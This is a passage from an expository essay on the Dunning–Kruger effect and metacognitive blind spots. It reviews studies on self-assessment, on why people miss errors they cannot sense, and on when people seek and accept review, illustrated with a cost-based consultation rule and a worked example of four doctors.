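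McIntosh and colleagues found that weak performers were less confident than strong ones, contrary to the popular picture of incompetent people as confident. They measured confidence bias as the midpoint between each person's average confidence in right answers and in wrong answers, so that people wouldn't seem more confident just because they had more right answers. Everyone had about the same low confidence in their wrong answers, but strong performers were much more confident in their right ones.

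It is harder to tell whether weak performers' confidence was low enough. The poorest performers barely beat chance, yet their average confidence rating was 2.3, close to the middle of the scale. McIntosh and colleagues argue that this was appropriate because the best performers gave about the same rating when they got a puzzle wrong. They suggest that people avoid the bottom of the scale because they take it to mean that an answer is probably wrong.

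Weak performers may have been well calibrated, but the ratings can't show this, because a scale from "very uncertain" to "very certain" has no rating that corresponds to a 50% chance of being right. The ratings can show that weak performers were less confident than strong ones.

### What caused the overestimation?

Weak performers' lower sensitivity might still explain why they overestimate themselves. McIntosh and colleagues examined this with path analysis, which divides the relation between two measures among the routes that could connect them. Here the measures were baseline skill and the error in people's global estimates, and the analysis allowed for four routes. Skilled people might make different errors because they scored higher on the test puzzles, had higher sensitivity, had higher efficiency, or were generally more confident.

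| Route from skill to error | Error in estimated rank | Error in estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| Test performance | −0.69 | −0.17 |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | +0.11 | −0.11 |
| Metacognitive efficiency | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Metacognitive bias | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Total | −0.54 | −0.29 |

A route with a negative number contributes to the Dunning–Kruger pattern, and one with a positive number reduces it. For rank, performance accounted for the whole pattern and metacognition slightly reduced it.

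The figures for score are much less clear. None of the four routes differed significantly from zero. When McIntosh and colleagues removed efficiency and bias from the model, the estimate for performance became −0.45. The estimate for sensitivity changed sign, from −0.11 to +0.15, so it isn't strong evidence in either direction.

McIntosh and colleagues conclude that their results "clearly refute" the dual-burden account of the pattern. The path analysis can't support such a strong conclusion, for three reasons.

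- The error is a person's estimate minus her performance, so a strong negative route through performance is partly a matter of arithmetic.
- Better insight should lower the estimates of people who would otherwise guess too high and raise those of people who would guess too low. A model that uses one straight line for each link can't represent both.
- They also compared their model with a simpler one that included only performance, and found the simpler one overwhelmingly better. But the simpler model leaves out the confidence data, so it has fewer measurements to predict, and the scores they compared are meaningful only for models of the same data.

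An earlier experiment gives better evidence about the cause. In *Wise Up*, McIntosh, Fowler and colleagues (2019) had people point at a dot or recall where it had been, and say after each attempt whether they had hit it. Less skilled people were worse at judging their attempts and, as usual, overestimated themselves more than skilled people did. The researchers then repeated the study but adjusted the difficulty for each person so that everyone succeeded equally often. Less skilled people were still worse at judging their attempts, but they no longer overestimated themselves more.

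In the second study, the extra overestimation disappeared along with the differences in performance, as the noise-plus-bias account predicts. If poor insight were enough to cause it, it should have remained. The result is limited to simple movement and memory tasks, and Kruger and Dunning expected the dual burden mainly in fields that depend on knowing the rules. McIntosh and colleagues also accept that differences in insight can contribute to the pattern, although they found them neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

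### Less information, but no sign of using it worse

Jansen and colleagues concluded that low performers are less able to tell whether they are correct, while McIntosh and colleagues concluded that low performers' metacognition is as good as anyone's. These conclusions are compatible because the first is about the error rate ε and the second is about efficiency. The error rate rises whenever a person misjudges more of her answers, whether she lacks information or uses it badly, but efficiency falls only if she uses it badly.

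A lack of information can raise the error rate by itself. On a 20-question test with five options per question, a weak student knows four answers and guesses the other 16. She assumes that all her guesses are wrong, but on average 3.2 of them are right by luck, so she misjudges 16% of her answers. A strong student knows 15 answers and guesses five. If she also assumes that her guesses are wrong, she misjudges one answer on average, or 5%. Both students know exactly which answers they guessed, so neither has better insight. Yet their error rates differ by more than they do in Jansen and colleagues' best-fitting models for students with these scores.

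Guessing also distorts other measures of how well people judge single answers, as Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*. Someone who rightly has little confidence in a guess will seem to have misjudged it if the guess happens to be right. This happens more often to weak performers, so multiple-choice tests can make their judgement look worse than it is.

Hu and colleagues avoided the problem by using tests that required people to recall the answers, where lucky guesses are rare. They combined data from 43 experiments, with 2,406 people in total. The participants studied items such as word pairs and predicted how likely they were to remember each one. People who remembered more were slightly worse at predicting which items they would remember, with a correlation of −.10. Hu and colleagues attribute this to good learners remembering more of the items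 they had expected to forget.

People made these predictions while studying, and they may be better or worse at judging an answer they have already given. The correlation is also small. But the result is further evidence that, once researchers remove the effects of guessing, people who do badly at a task aren't necessarily bad at judging themselves.

There is less evidence about adults outside universities. In their 2026 study, McIntosh and colleagues gave 537 British adults a test of biology and reasoning about probability, and asked how confident they were in each answer. People who knew less were less confident, even after the researchers adjusted for how many answers each person got right. The test did not meet the assumptions needed to calculate sensitivity or efficiency, so the study can't show whether less knowledgeable people used their information as well as others did.

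The evidence on efficiency therefore comes mainly from one study of students solving two-choice puzzles. Those puzzles suit signal detection theory, which assumes that people make mistakes because their evidence is noisy. But the weakest students on the 1999 card problems most likely made their mistakes by following the same wrong rule throughout. McIntosh and colleagues treat the confident use of a wrong rule as a special case.

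*How Single Mistakes Go Undetected By Low Performers*, a conference poster from May 2026 (Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien, 2026), suggests that low performers' failure to notice single mistakes may not be so rare. The researchers gave 383 undergraduates a 20-question multiple-choice English test and asked them to judge each answer. Low performers were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers, which the researchers take as support for the dual-burden account.

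This evidence is preliminary, and the abstract leaves out how confident the students were, how they compared with high performers, and how efficiently they used their information. High confidence in both kinds of answer could also reflect a general tendency to give high ratings. But if fuller results confirm the finding, the difference between the tasks could explain why it conflicts with the puzzle study. Students who can't work out a pattern of shapes may well notice that they are guessing, whereas an answer based on a wrong rule of English doesn't feel like a guess, because the student has a reason for it.

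## Errors that people cannot sense

A metacognitive blind spot is a mistake that someone makes with as much confidence as she has in her right answers.

A blind spot is an error that a person makes while feeling as sure as when they are right. A doctor who hesitates over a diagnosis and then gets it wrong doesn't have one, because her doubt was a warning, even if she ignored it. General overconfidence is also a different problem. Ben was far too confident in his quiz answers, but he was 90% sure of the right ones and only 80% sure of the wrong ones. A teacher who knew his habits could lower all his confidence ratings and still find his errors by checking the answers with the lower ratings. This doesn't work for a blind spot, because the right and wrong answers have the same rating both before and after it is lowered.

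Even skilled, well-calibrated people can have blind spots. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans, gets 95 right and is 95% sure of every one. She is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which readings are wrong, so all five of her mistakes are blind spots. If a colleague has time to reread only five scans and picks them at random, there is a 77% chance that he will find none of the mistakes.

According to Dunning, people cannot directly sense whether an answer is correct, so they rely on signs that usually go with being correct, such as how quickly the answer came and how familiar the topic is. These signs can mislead. For example, just after answering questions about China, people are more confident that they can answer other questions about China. When a wrong answer comes with the same signs as a right one, it feels right, and the person has a blind spot.

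### A wrong rule applied every time

Many schoolchildren work out 33 − 17 as 24. In each column they take the smaller digit from the larger, so they subtract 1 from 3 and 3 from 7. They follow this rule carefully, and it gives the right answer to problems like 38 − 17, where there is nothing to borrow.

Adults make the same kind of mistake with money. Williams, Dunning and Kruger (2013) asked people financial questions and had them estimate the chance that each answer was right. One question was similar to asking how much £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% a year, compounded annually. The answer is 100 × 1.05²⁰, or about £265. Some people assume that the investment earns £5 every year and answer £200. Dunning reports that people who used this straight-line rule were quite confident, while people without a firm theory were more aware that they didn't know.

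Williams and Dunning also went back to the 1999 card problems and picked out the 36 students who had treated all ten problems the same way. Of these, 28 had used the right method and solved all ten, while the other eight had solved none. People who make consistent mistakes on these problems typically turn over only the card with the vowel, or that card and the one with the kind of number the rule mentions. On average, the 28 thought they had solved 8.9 problems and the eight thought they had solved 8.3.

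Eight people are too few to show that the two groups were equally confident. The eight also ranked their test scores 13 percentile points lower than the 28 did, although that difference could be due to chance. Because Williams and Dunning picked the eight for scoring zero, we would expect some overestimation from regression to the mean.

Regression doesn't explain why these eight were so much more confident than other students who also got almost everything wrong. The 37 students in the bottom quartile thought they had solved 5.5 problems on average. If the eight thought they had solved 8.3, the other 29 must have averaged about 4.7. The most likely reason is that the eight had a rule and the others were improvising.

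In another experiment, Williams and Dunning showed that working in an orderly way can raise confidence by itself. The caricaturist Al Hirschfeld hid his daughter's name, Nina, in his drawings, and participants had to find it. A computer uncovered each drawing one square at a time, either in the same order for every drawing or in a different order each time. The two groups performed equally well, but the people who saw the same order each time thought they had done better.

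Experts can also be drawn to a rule. Dunning cites Philip Tetlock's research on experts who forecast world events. "Hedgehogs", who applied one grand theory to every forecast, were less accurate than the more flexible "foxes" but more confident.

### Solutions that never come to mind

People can feel more or less sure of an answer they have given, but not of one that never occurred to them. Dunning's example is a couple making their house safe for a new baby. They put gates on the stairs, wonder about the electrical sockets and look up what to do. It never occurs to them that the cord of a window blind could strangle the baby, so they bring her home confident that the house is safe.

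Caputo and Dunning (2005) studied such omissions with Boggle, a game in which players search a four-by-four grid of letters for words. Participants spent three minutes on each of three grids and then rated their ability and performance. Some participants received grids with many more words than others, which let the researchers test whether people's self-ratings accounted for the words they had missed.

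People who found more words rated their ability higher, but their ratings were unrelated to how many words they had missed. In the study's statistical model, words found had a weight of 0.63 and words missed had a weight of 0.00. On average, people thought they had missed 18 words when they had missed 154, and their guesses were unrelated to the true numbers.

Vocabulary explains part of the gap between 18 and 154. The 15 words in Dunning's sample grid include "knop" and "glop", and a player who doesn't know these words could not have found them even with far more than three minutes. But vocabulary doesn't explain why people rated themselves no lower when they had missed more words.

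Confidence in individual answers can't reveal this kind of error. A player who is certain of every word on her list, and right about each one, is perfectly calibrated, but she may still have missed most of the words in the grid.

Caputo and Dunning found the same thing among people working in their own field. They planted varying numbers of flaws in four studies and emailed psychology graduate students around the United States, asking them to criticise the methods. When the students then rated how well they had done, their ratings took no account of the flaws they had missed, although finding such flaws is a large part of a psychologist's training.

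In a passage that The Psychologist quotes, the researchers admit that they must have left out things they could have done in their own research, and that they don't know what those things are.

### Understanding that fails when spelled out

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood things like flush toilets, helicopters and cylinder locks, then to write a detailed explanation of how each one worked, and then to rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

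The illusion is more specific than general overconfidence. People overrated their understanding of devices and of natural phenomena such as tides and rainbows, but they were much more accurate about whether they knew the names of capital cities, how to bake a cake or the plot of a film. A plausible reason is that people can find out at once whether they know the capital of Peru by trying to recall it, but hardly anyone runs through the workings of a lock before claiming to understand it.

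Fatigue or discouragement from writing explanations probably does not account for the lower ratings, because people did not also mark down their knowledge of recipes and film plots after describing them. A change of standard is harder to rule out. Someone who first says she understands a toilet may mean that she can use one and perhaps unblock it. If she learns that "understanding" meant more than that only when a researcher asks for a full account of the mechanism, her first rating would have been a reasonable answer to a vaguer question.

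Mills and Keil later studied the illusion in children in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (2004), with 48 children in each of three school grades from kindergarten to fourth grade. Dunning cites another later study, by Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla, in which people claimed they could explain their favourite candidate's position on an important issue but often couldn't when asked.

Scientists may have the illusion too. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) notes that, on some recent views, scientists are not so different from lay people, whose explanations are coarse and full of gaps. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) also argues that we should take this possibility seriously in science, but its argument starts from Keil's experiments on ordinary people, which are only indirect evidence about scientists.

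### Bias seen only in other people

In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight biases to 24 Stanford students. One was the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated the average American's susceptibility at 6.75 and their own at 5.31. Another class rated their classmates' susceptibility at 5.85 and their own at 5.05. The smaller gap suggests that the first class's ratings partly reflected a low opinion of the average American.

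The second class claimed no such advantage over their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a project would take. Pronin and colleagues attribute the difference to whether people notice a failing. Procrastinators know they are putting something off, and people who underestimate a project find out when they miss the deadline, but a biased judgement feels like any other judgement. Pronin (2007) adds that people check for bias by introspection and rely heavily on what they find, although bias tends to work outside awareness.

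A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport makes this explanation less certain, because the biases that are hard to notice are mostly also embarrassing to admit. Across 16 biases, the travellers' tendency to see themselves as less biased than other travellers correlated .70 with how badly the bias reflects on a person, but only .42 with how hard it is to notice, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. Vanity may therefore explain much of this tendency.

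Pronin and colleagues also tested whether people would recognise a bias they had just shown. They asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and predicted how they would score on the most objective measures available. Only 19 of the 79 expected a less flattering result. The other 60 stood by their ratings or thought they had been too modest.

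If these 91 students were typical of Stanford, at most 45 of them were in the better half. So up to 45 of the 60 may have been right about themselves, but at least 15 were wrong and stayed wrong after reading about the bias.

A third experiment avoids this difficulty by assigning success at random. Pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence, and the experimenter told one student in each pair that she had done well and the other that she had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student who was told she had done well thought the test more valid than her partner did.

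The experimenter then told them that people tend to trust tests on which they do well, and asked how much this had affected them and their partners. Students in those 15 pairs saw some bias in themselves but more in their partners, rating the score's influence at 3.6 for themselves and 4.3 for their partners on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap came almost entirely from the students with good scores.

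*Bias blind spot*, an online encyclopedia article on doc.surf, reports early evidence that people who do well on decision-making tasks are no less likely than others to think they are unusually free of bias.

### Medical students who failed without knowing it

In 2006 Vnuk, Owen and Plummer filmed 95 first-year medical students at Flinders University in Australia as they resuscitated a manikin. The students graded themselves on a six-point scale, then did so again after watching their films. One expert graded all the films on the same scale, following international guidelines. By Dunning's account, the expert failed 36 students. Only three students thought they had failed when they first graded themselves, and 17 thought so after watching their films.

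Dunning cites this result as one that avoids regression to the mean. We can compare how many students in the whole class failed with how many thought they had, without sorting them by a noisy score. Luck will have pushed some competent students below the pass mark and lifted others above it, so it is unlikely to explain most of the difference between three and 36.

Other explanations are possible. There was only one expert, and if that expert was unusually strict, more students would have failed. The students knew that they could fail by missing steps, doing them in the wrong order or working too slowly, but a beginner may not know how slow is too slow. Vnuk and colleagues suggest that the students lacked a benchmark, and that their attitudes may also have contributed. Some may have suspected that they had failed and been reluctant to say so. A student could also give herself a pass while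 having serious doubts.

The study also doesn't show that weak students judged themselves less accurately than strong ones did. Vnuk and colleagues measured agreement between the students and the expert as a weighted kappa of 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most of the 59 students who passed correctly thought they had, but only because nearly everyone in the class thought they had passed. We'd expect this result if the whole class were optimistic and nobody had much insight.

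The film also helped less than Dunning's figures suggest. Kappa after the film was 0.002, so the students' grades agreed with the expert's no better than before, and the increase from three to 17 does not show that 14 more students saw what they had done wrong. The film seems to have made some students harsher on themselves without making them better judges, and some of the 17 may have passed. However, kappa covered all six grades, so it could have missed a small improvement at the pass mark.

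### What brings such errors to light

People who watch a film of themselves can only spot the mistakes they know are mistakes. Student nurses who watched themselves dressing a wound noticed nearly all their errors with gloves but very few with swabs. However, *The Role of Videotaped Clinical Skills Aggregated Peer Evaluations* describes a study by Mitchell and colleagues in which medical students were significantly better at assessing themselves after watching films of their practical exams. Video generally works better when an expert goes through it with the student.

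Seeing other people's work may not help the least skilled judge their own either. In a study by Hodges and colleagues that Dunning describes, medical students watched films of other students interviewing patients. The viewers who were best at interviewing then raised their self-ratings, bringing them closer to their supervisors' views, but the worst did not change theirs.

Showing people exactly what they missed is more effective. When Caputo and Dunning gave the Boggle players a list of all the words in their grids, the players began to count missed words against themselves, and the weight of those words in their ratings of their own ability went from 0.00 to −0.29. The graduate students also lowered their ratings of their skills in research methods when they learned which flaws they had overlooked. But they did not lower their ratings of the skills they used in their own research, where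 an unnoticed flaw would harm them most.

A lower self-rating is not always more accurate. In a follow-up experiment, Boggle players who learned which words they had missed bet less money on beating another student. But their opponents would probably miss most of the words too, so missing many words was little reason to expect to lose. People make a similar mistake on hard quizzes when they know they did badly but forget that everyone else did too.

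All of these methods require someone else to supply a film, an example or the answers. People can write out an explanation on their own, and they discover a gap when they reach a step they can't describe. This probably won't expose a wrong rule, though, because someone applying a wrong rule can describe every step. For example, someone who thinks that £100 at 5% compound interest earns £5 every year can explain her whole calculation. In the 1999 card experiment, the untrained low scorers likewise stayed about as confident as before when they reviewed their wrong answers.

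## How people decide to ask for review

Many errors are found only when someone else looks at the work, so it matters when people ask for review. Asking about everything would catch the most errors, but it would take up the reviewer's time and delay decisions. A doctor on a night shift, for example, can't wake her senior colleague for every patient on the ward.

She can weigh these costs with a simple rule. Consult when

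p × L > c

- p is the chance, in her own judgement, that her decision is wrong.
- L is the loss an error would cause if nobody corrected it.
- c is the cost of consulting.

If an uncorrected error would be ten times as bad as the trouble of getting a review, and the review would always correct the error, she should ask for one whenever she is less than 90% sure she is right. If the reviewer would catch only half of her errors, a review is worth half as much, and she should ask only when she is less than 80% sure.

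Someone deciding whether to ask for review can often find out roughly how serious a mistake would be and how much trouble it would be to call someone and check. Their chance of being wrong is harder to estimate, because they have only their own confidence to go on. An AI agent that decides for itself when to escalate needs a similar estimate of its chance of error.

### Four doctors who make the same number of mistakes

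Suppose four doctors, who differ only in their confidence, each make 100 decisions and get 20 wrong. Each review counts as a loss of 1 and each uncorrected error as a loss of 10. All four follow the rule, so they ask for review of any decision they are less than 90% sure of.

| Doctor | Confidence | Decisions reviewed | Errors left uncorrected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% in all 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
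| B | About 98% in 60, 52.5% in 40 | 40 | 1 | 50 |
| C | 95% in all 100 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| D | 99% in 60, 85% in 40 | 40 | 1 | 50 |

Doctor A is perfectly calibrated but, like Anna with her quiz, can't tell which of her decisions are wrong. She gives each one a 20% chance of being a mistake, so she expects to lose 2 by leaving it alone and only 1 by asking. She therefore asks about all of them, which catches every error, but 80 of the reviews are of decisions that were right.

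Doctor B is also calibrated, and she can tell which decisions she is more likely to get wrong. She gets 59 of the first 60 decisions right and 21 of the other 40. By asking about those 40, she catches 19 errors. She loses 10 for the remaining error, which she would not have asked about under any reasonable threshold because she was as sure of that decision as of the 59 right ones.

Doctor C thinks each decision has a 5% chance of being wrong, so she expects to lose only 0.5 per decision by not asking. She never asks, makes 20 errors, and loses 200.

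Doctor D is overconfident about every decision, and badly so about the 40 difficult ones, each of which she thinks she has an 85% chance of getting right. Because 85% is still below the 90% threshold for asking, she asks about the same 40 decisions as Doctor B and has the same total loss of 50. If she had picked 40 decisions at random, she would have caught eight errors on average, and her average loss would have been 160.

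If someone asked the doctors how many decisions they had got right, C would say 95 and D would say about 93. They are almost equally overconfident, yet C's mistakes and reviews cost four times as much as D's. A and B would both correctly say 80, but A's mistakes and reviews cost twice as much as B's. So a person's global self-estimate, which most research on the Dunning–Kruger effect measures, doesn't determine how good she is at seeking review.

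D's overconfidence does no harm here only because the threshold happens to fall between her two levels of confidence. If an uncorrected error meant a loss of 5 instead of 10, the rule would be to ask when less than 80% sure. D would then stop asking and lose 100 from her 20 errors. B would still ask about her 40 difficult decisions, and her total loss would be 45.

### Whether people act on their doubts

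The example assumes that people ask more often when they are less sure. This is hard to test because people are usually more confident when they are more accurate. Someone who asks for more information on hard questions might be reacting to the difficulty rather than to a feeling of doubt.

Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, varied people's confidence while keeping their accuracy the same. Participants judged whether a group of patches was redder or bluer on average. The evidence could be weak, for example with every patch a slightly reddish purple, or variable, with some patches clearly red and others clearly blue. The researchers balanced the two kinds of evidence so that people were right equally often with both, but people felt less sure when the evidence was variable. Twenty participants could get further information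 before answering, and they did so more often in the condition where they felt less sure. A preregistered second experiment with 50 people gave the same result.

*A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence*, a follow-up study that used colours, supports this conclusion in a different way. Its analysis used people's accuracy, their speed and the colours themselves to predict how often they chose to see the colours again. When the researchers added confidence, it predicted those choices, and none of the other measures remained a statistically significant predictor.

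In *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty*, Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues (2020) describe an experiment close to the consultation rule, because participants had to give up points to get more information. The researchers tested 370 American adults and then repeated the study with another 364. On each of 100 trials, a participant judged which of two flickering boxes held more dots and said how confident she was. She could then choose to see a clearer version before giving a final answer. A correct final answer earned 100 points, and seeing the clearer version deducted 5 points in some blocks of trials and 20 in others.

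The best rule was to buy the clearer version whenever the chance of error was above a threshold, which was somewhat higher than 5% at the low price and somewhat higher than 20% at the high price. The thresholds would have been exactly 5% and 20% if the clearer version had guaranteed a right answer. Participants' choices broadly fit this rule. They bought less often when they were confident and when the price was high, and more often after a wrong first answer, although nobody had told them it was wrong. Those who bought more often earned more points, which suggests that many of the others bought too rarely.

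Schulz and colleagues were mainly interested in why some people ask less than others. They described each person's choices with this formula:

P(ask) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × cost))

- β₀ is the person's general willingness to ask.
- β₁ is how strongly her confidence affects the choice. It is usually negative, because people ask less when they are sure.
- β₂ is how strongly the price affects it, and is also usually negative.

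The participants had filled in questionnaires that measured dogmatism, a rigid way of holding beliefs whatever their content. More dogmatic people had a lower β₀, so they asked less in general. Their β₁ was closer to zero, so doubt had less effect on whether they asked. They reacted to the price like everyone else.

The dogmatic participants were not detectably more confident or less accurate in their first answers. They seem to have had the same doubts as other people but acted on them less, and their final answers were worse as a result. Schulz and colleagues call forming confidence "metacognitive monitoring" and using it to guide action "metacognitive control", and the problem here was control. The difference was small, since willingness to ask accounted for only about 1% of the variation in dogmatism, but it appeared even in a task about dots, where hardly anyone has beliefs to defend.

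People also rely on their confidence when it is a poor guide to their accuracy. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which French participants judged whether headlines about democracy, social justice and ecology were true. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, but they were still more willing to pay a small fee for information about a headline when they were less sure of their answer. In a case like this, a person who consistently seeks review when unsure can still check correct answers and miss wrong ones.

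A little knowledge may make this worse. In an experiment from *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, people given a small amount of relevant knowledge looked for further information less often than people given none, by about 15 percentage points, and less often than people given more, by about 22 points. Similarly, on the financial questions, people with a wrong rule were more confident than people with no rule.

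Outside the laboratory, people who think they know a subject also tend to look things up less. *Thinking without knowing*, a study of blackjack players' confidence, cites earlier research in which consumers who felt knowledgeable were less likely to use an educational website about mortgages, and left it sooner when they did. Some of them probably did know more about mortgages and had less to learn from the site, so using it less wasn't necessarily a mistake.

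### What people do with advice

The consultation rule also assumes that people accept a correction when they get one. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. They suggest this is because people know the reasons for their own opinions but can't see the adviser's. They also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

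Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured how far people move. He asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, showed them another student's estimate for each, and let them answer again. The weight a student gave to the advice is

weight = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A student who ignores the advice gives it a weight of 0, one who adopts it gives it 1, and one who moves halfway towards it gives it 0.5. The average weight was 0.27. In Yaniv's sample question, a student thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and the adviser says 1830. With a weight of 0.27, she would change her answer to about 1885. The canal opened in 1869, so moving halfway would have put her within two years of the correct date.

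The computer picked the advisers at random from a pool of students, so a typical participant had no reason to think she knew more than her advisers. Someone who knows a lot of history has a reason to discount a random student's guess, and the more knowledgeable participants discounted it more. But 28 of the 30 participants gave the advice a weight below 0.5, and those 28 can hardly all have known much more history than their advisers. The advice still made their answers more accurate, but by less than it could have.

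*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) found the same tendency in a much larger sample of 17,296 people, combined from 129 datasets. On average, people moved 37% of the way towards advice when they had no particular information about its quality, 48% when the description of the adviser suggested that the advice was good, and 32% when it suggested that the advice was poor.

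Correcting people's view of their own competence may not be enough to make them listen to advice. In one experiment in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026), the researchers told participants how they and their advisers compared, and participants also got feedback after every trial. They still trusted their own judgements more than the facts justified, and left an average of 13% in accuracy gains unrealised. This is evidence against the explanation that people underuse advice because they overrate themselves compared with their advisers.

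*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, defends the habit of discounting advice on the grounds that participants in these experiments also live in a world where trusting others too much can be very harmful, so some general caution may serve them well. This defence is plausible for advice from strangers, but weaker for a junior doctor who ignores a senior colleague whose job includes checking her work.

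In Yaniv's experiment, everyone received advice whether they wanted it or not, and people who ask for advice may be more willing to take it. But review loses much of its value when people don't take the advice. If Doctor B accepted only half of the corrections to her 19 difficult errors, her total cost would rise from 50 to 145. Requiring a reviewer to approve a decision before it takes effect avoids this problem, because the person can't go ahead without that approval.

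### Doctors with easy and hard cases

In 2013, Meyer and colleagues studied confidence and requests for help among 118 general internists in the United States. Each doctor tried to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors got 55% of the easier cases right and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

Before seeing the final test results, the doctors could also ask for further tests, second opinions, referrals or reference materials. The more confident they were, the fewer tests they asked for, as we would expect from the consultation rule. They asked for more reference materials on the harder cases. But according to *Bold and Wrong*, an article from CRICO, the insurer of Harvard's teaching hospitals, they generally did not ask for more tests or consultations on those cases.

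Overconfidence is clearly part of the reason, since doctors who don't realise that a case is harder have no reason to treat it differently. But if we read 6.4 out of 10 as a 64% chance of being right, these doctors thought they had a 36% chance of being wrong. With the costs in the four-doctor example, someone who is 64% or even 72% sure should ask for review, so the doctors' own doubts gave them a reason to ask about both the easier and the harder cases. However, a rating out of 10 isn't necessarily a probability, and no patient would suffer if a doctor got a written case wrong.

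Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, found a similar gap between confidence and requests for help. They gave eight written cases to 117 internal medicine residents at two Dutch hospitals and one American one. The residents were about 12 percentage points more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones, so they had some sense of which were wrong. But they said they had wanted extra resources for 59% of their correct diagnoses and 68% of their wrong ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

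In the same study, differences in residents' average confidence accounted for only 3% of the variation in accuracy between residents. The true figure may be higher, because eight cases are too few to measure anyone's accuracy well. Still, a supervisor would have learned more by asking a resident which of her diagnoses she was least sure of than by asking how confident she was in general.

Doctors may act differently with real patients than with written cases. *Frequency and predictors of unspecific medical diagnoses in the emergency department*, a 2022 study, compared real patients who received a vague diagnosis with those who received a specific one. The doctors had used no more diagnostic resources on those with a vague diagnosis. This is a little surprising, because a doctor who gives a vague diagnosis presumably knows that she is unsure. But she may have ruled out everything dangerous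 and reasonably decided that another test wasn't worth doing.

*Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, 2025) reviewed 77 studies of clinicians' confidence. The 33 that examined calibration provided little evidence that clinicians were well calibrated. Some found clinicians overconfident and others found them underconfident. On harder cases, confidence often stayed much the same while accuracy fell. More than half of the 77 studies used written cases, and Aiyer and colleagues did not assess the studies' quality.

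The evidence linking confidence to the search for more information appears mixed. In one study, US hospital doctors with lower confidence ordered more tests. In another, doctors with higher confidence referred more patients to specialists, which seems surprising. One possible explanation is that a doctor who is sure of the diagnosis also knows which specialist should treat the patient. She would then be referring the patient for treatment rather than asking anyone to check her diagnosis. Counting referrals or tests is therefore an unreliable way to measure how often doctors seek review.

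### Not noticing and not asking

A doctor who doesn't call her senior may have seen no need to, or she may have seen the need and kept quiet because calling takes time, because she wants to look capable, or because she fears the reaction. A colleague who sees only that she didn't call can't tell which.

In the consultation rule, the doctor who sees no need to consult underestimates p, the chance that she is wrong. The doctor who keeps quiet may have p about right, but she adds her own embarrassment to c, the cost of consulting. She may also give too little weight to L, the harm from an error, because most of it falls on the patient.

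Suppose Doctor B gets a new, bad-tempered senior colleague. Each call now carries a loss of 4 for her embarrassment, as well as the loss of 1 for the colleague's time. She therefore calls only when she thinks she is more likely than not to be wrong. Each of her 40 difficult decisions has a 47.5% chance of being wrong, so she stops calling altogether, and her 20 errors produce a loss of 200, the same as Doctor C's errors.

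The two doctors need different help. If the hospital replaces the bad-tempered colleague with a friendly one, B will go back to asking about her 40 difficult decisions. C won't call the friendly colleague either, because she never thinks she has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Unlike B, who already has a good idea which of her decisions go wrong, C needs to find out. A rule that requires a call in certain situations, whatever the doctor thinks, could help both, but only in situations that someone had foreseen.

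Researchers can tell the two problems apart only if they know how confident people were when they decided not to ask. Schulz and colleagues had that information, so their dogmatic participants are good evidence of people who have doubts and don't act on them. The residents who worried about their credibility when deciding whether to seek help had also noticed that they might need it. A survey of whether trainees hesitate to call, like the UK one, can identify people like B but will miss people like C.

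Aiyer and colleagues cite evidence that junior clinicians may be less likely to point out possible errors, or to share information only they have, when more experienced clinicians are present. Clinicians may also sound more certain than they are, because colleagues listen more to people who sound confident. This makes it harder for others to notice when a clinician needs help.

Concern for reputation can also make people ask more. Yaniv mentions research on accountants, who seek advice on complex audits partly for appearances and partly to make their decisions easier to justify. Asking also shares the responsibility if things go wrong. An accountant with these motives might seek advice even on a decision she is sure of, because she expects people to question it later.

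A small deterrent to asking may even be useful. If nothing discouraged a junior from calling a senior, she might call about everything, and the senior might stop giving each question much thought. A small deterrent encourages her to save her calls for cases where she has real doubts. This argument only works if she can tell which cases those are, and it doesn't justify a deterrent strong enough to stop Doctor B from calling.

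A study of trainee surgeons suggests how hard it can be for beginners to notice that they need help. In *Description of the Dunning-Kruger effect in general surgery residents during laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Porto, Frati and colleagues (2024) had 40 first-year residents remove a pig's gallbladder by keyhole surgery, with an experienced surgeon guiding them. The residents rated their own performance out of 10, and two other surgeons rated it from video. The ten weakest residents gave themselves 5.1 on average and the ten strongest gave themselves 6.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The surgeons gave the weakest group 3.8 and the strongest group 8.1.

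In the study by Porto and colleagues, the strongest residents underrated themselves by 2.0 points, while the weakest overrated themselves by only 1.3, as the noise-plus-bias account predicts for a slightly pessimistic group. The researchers nevertheless conclude that they demonstrated the Dunning–Kruger effect.

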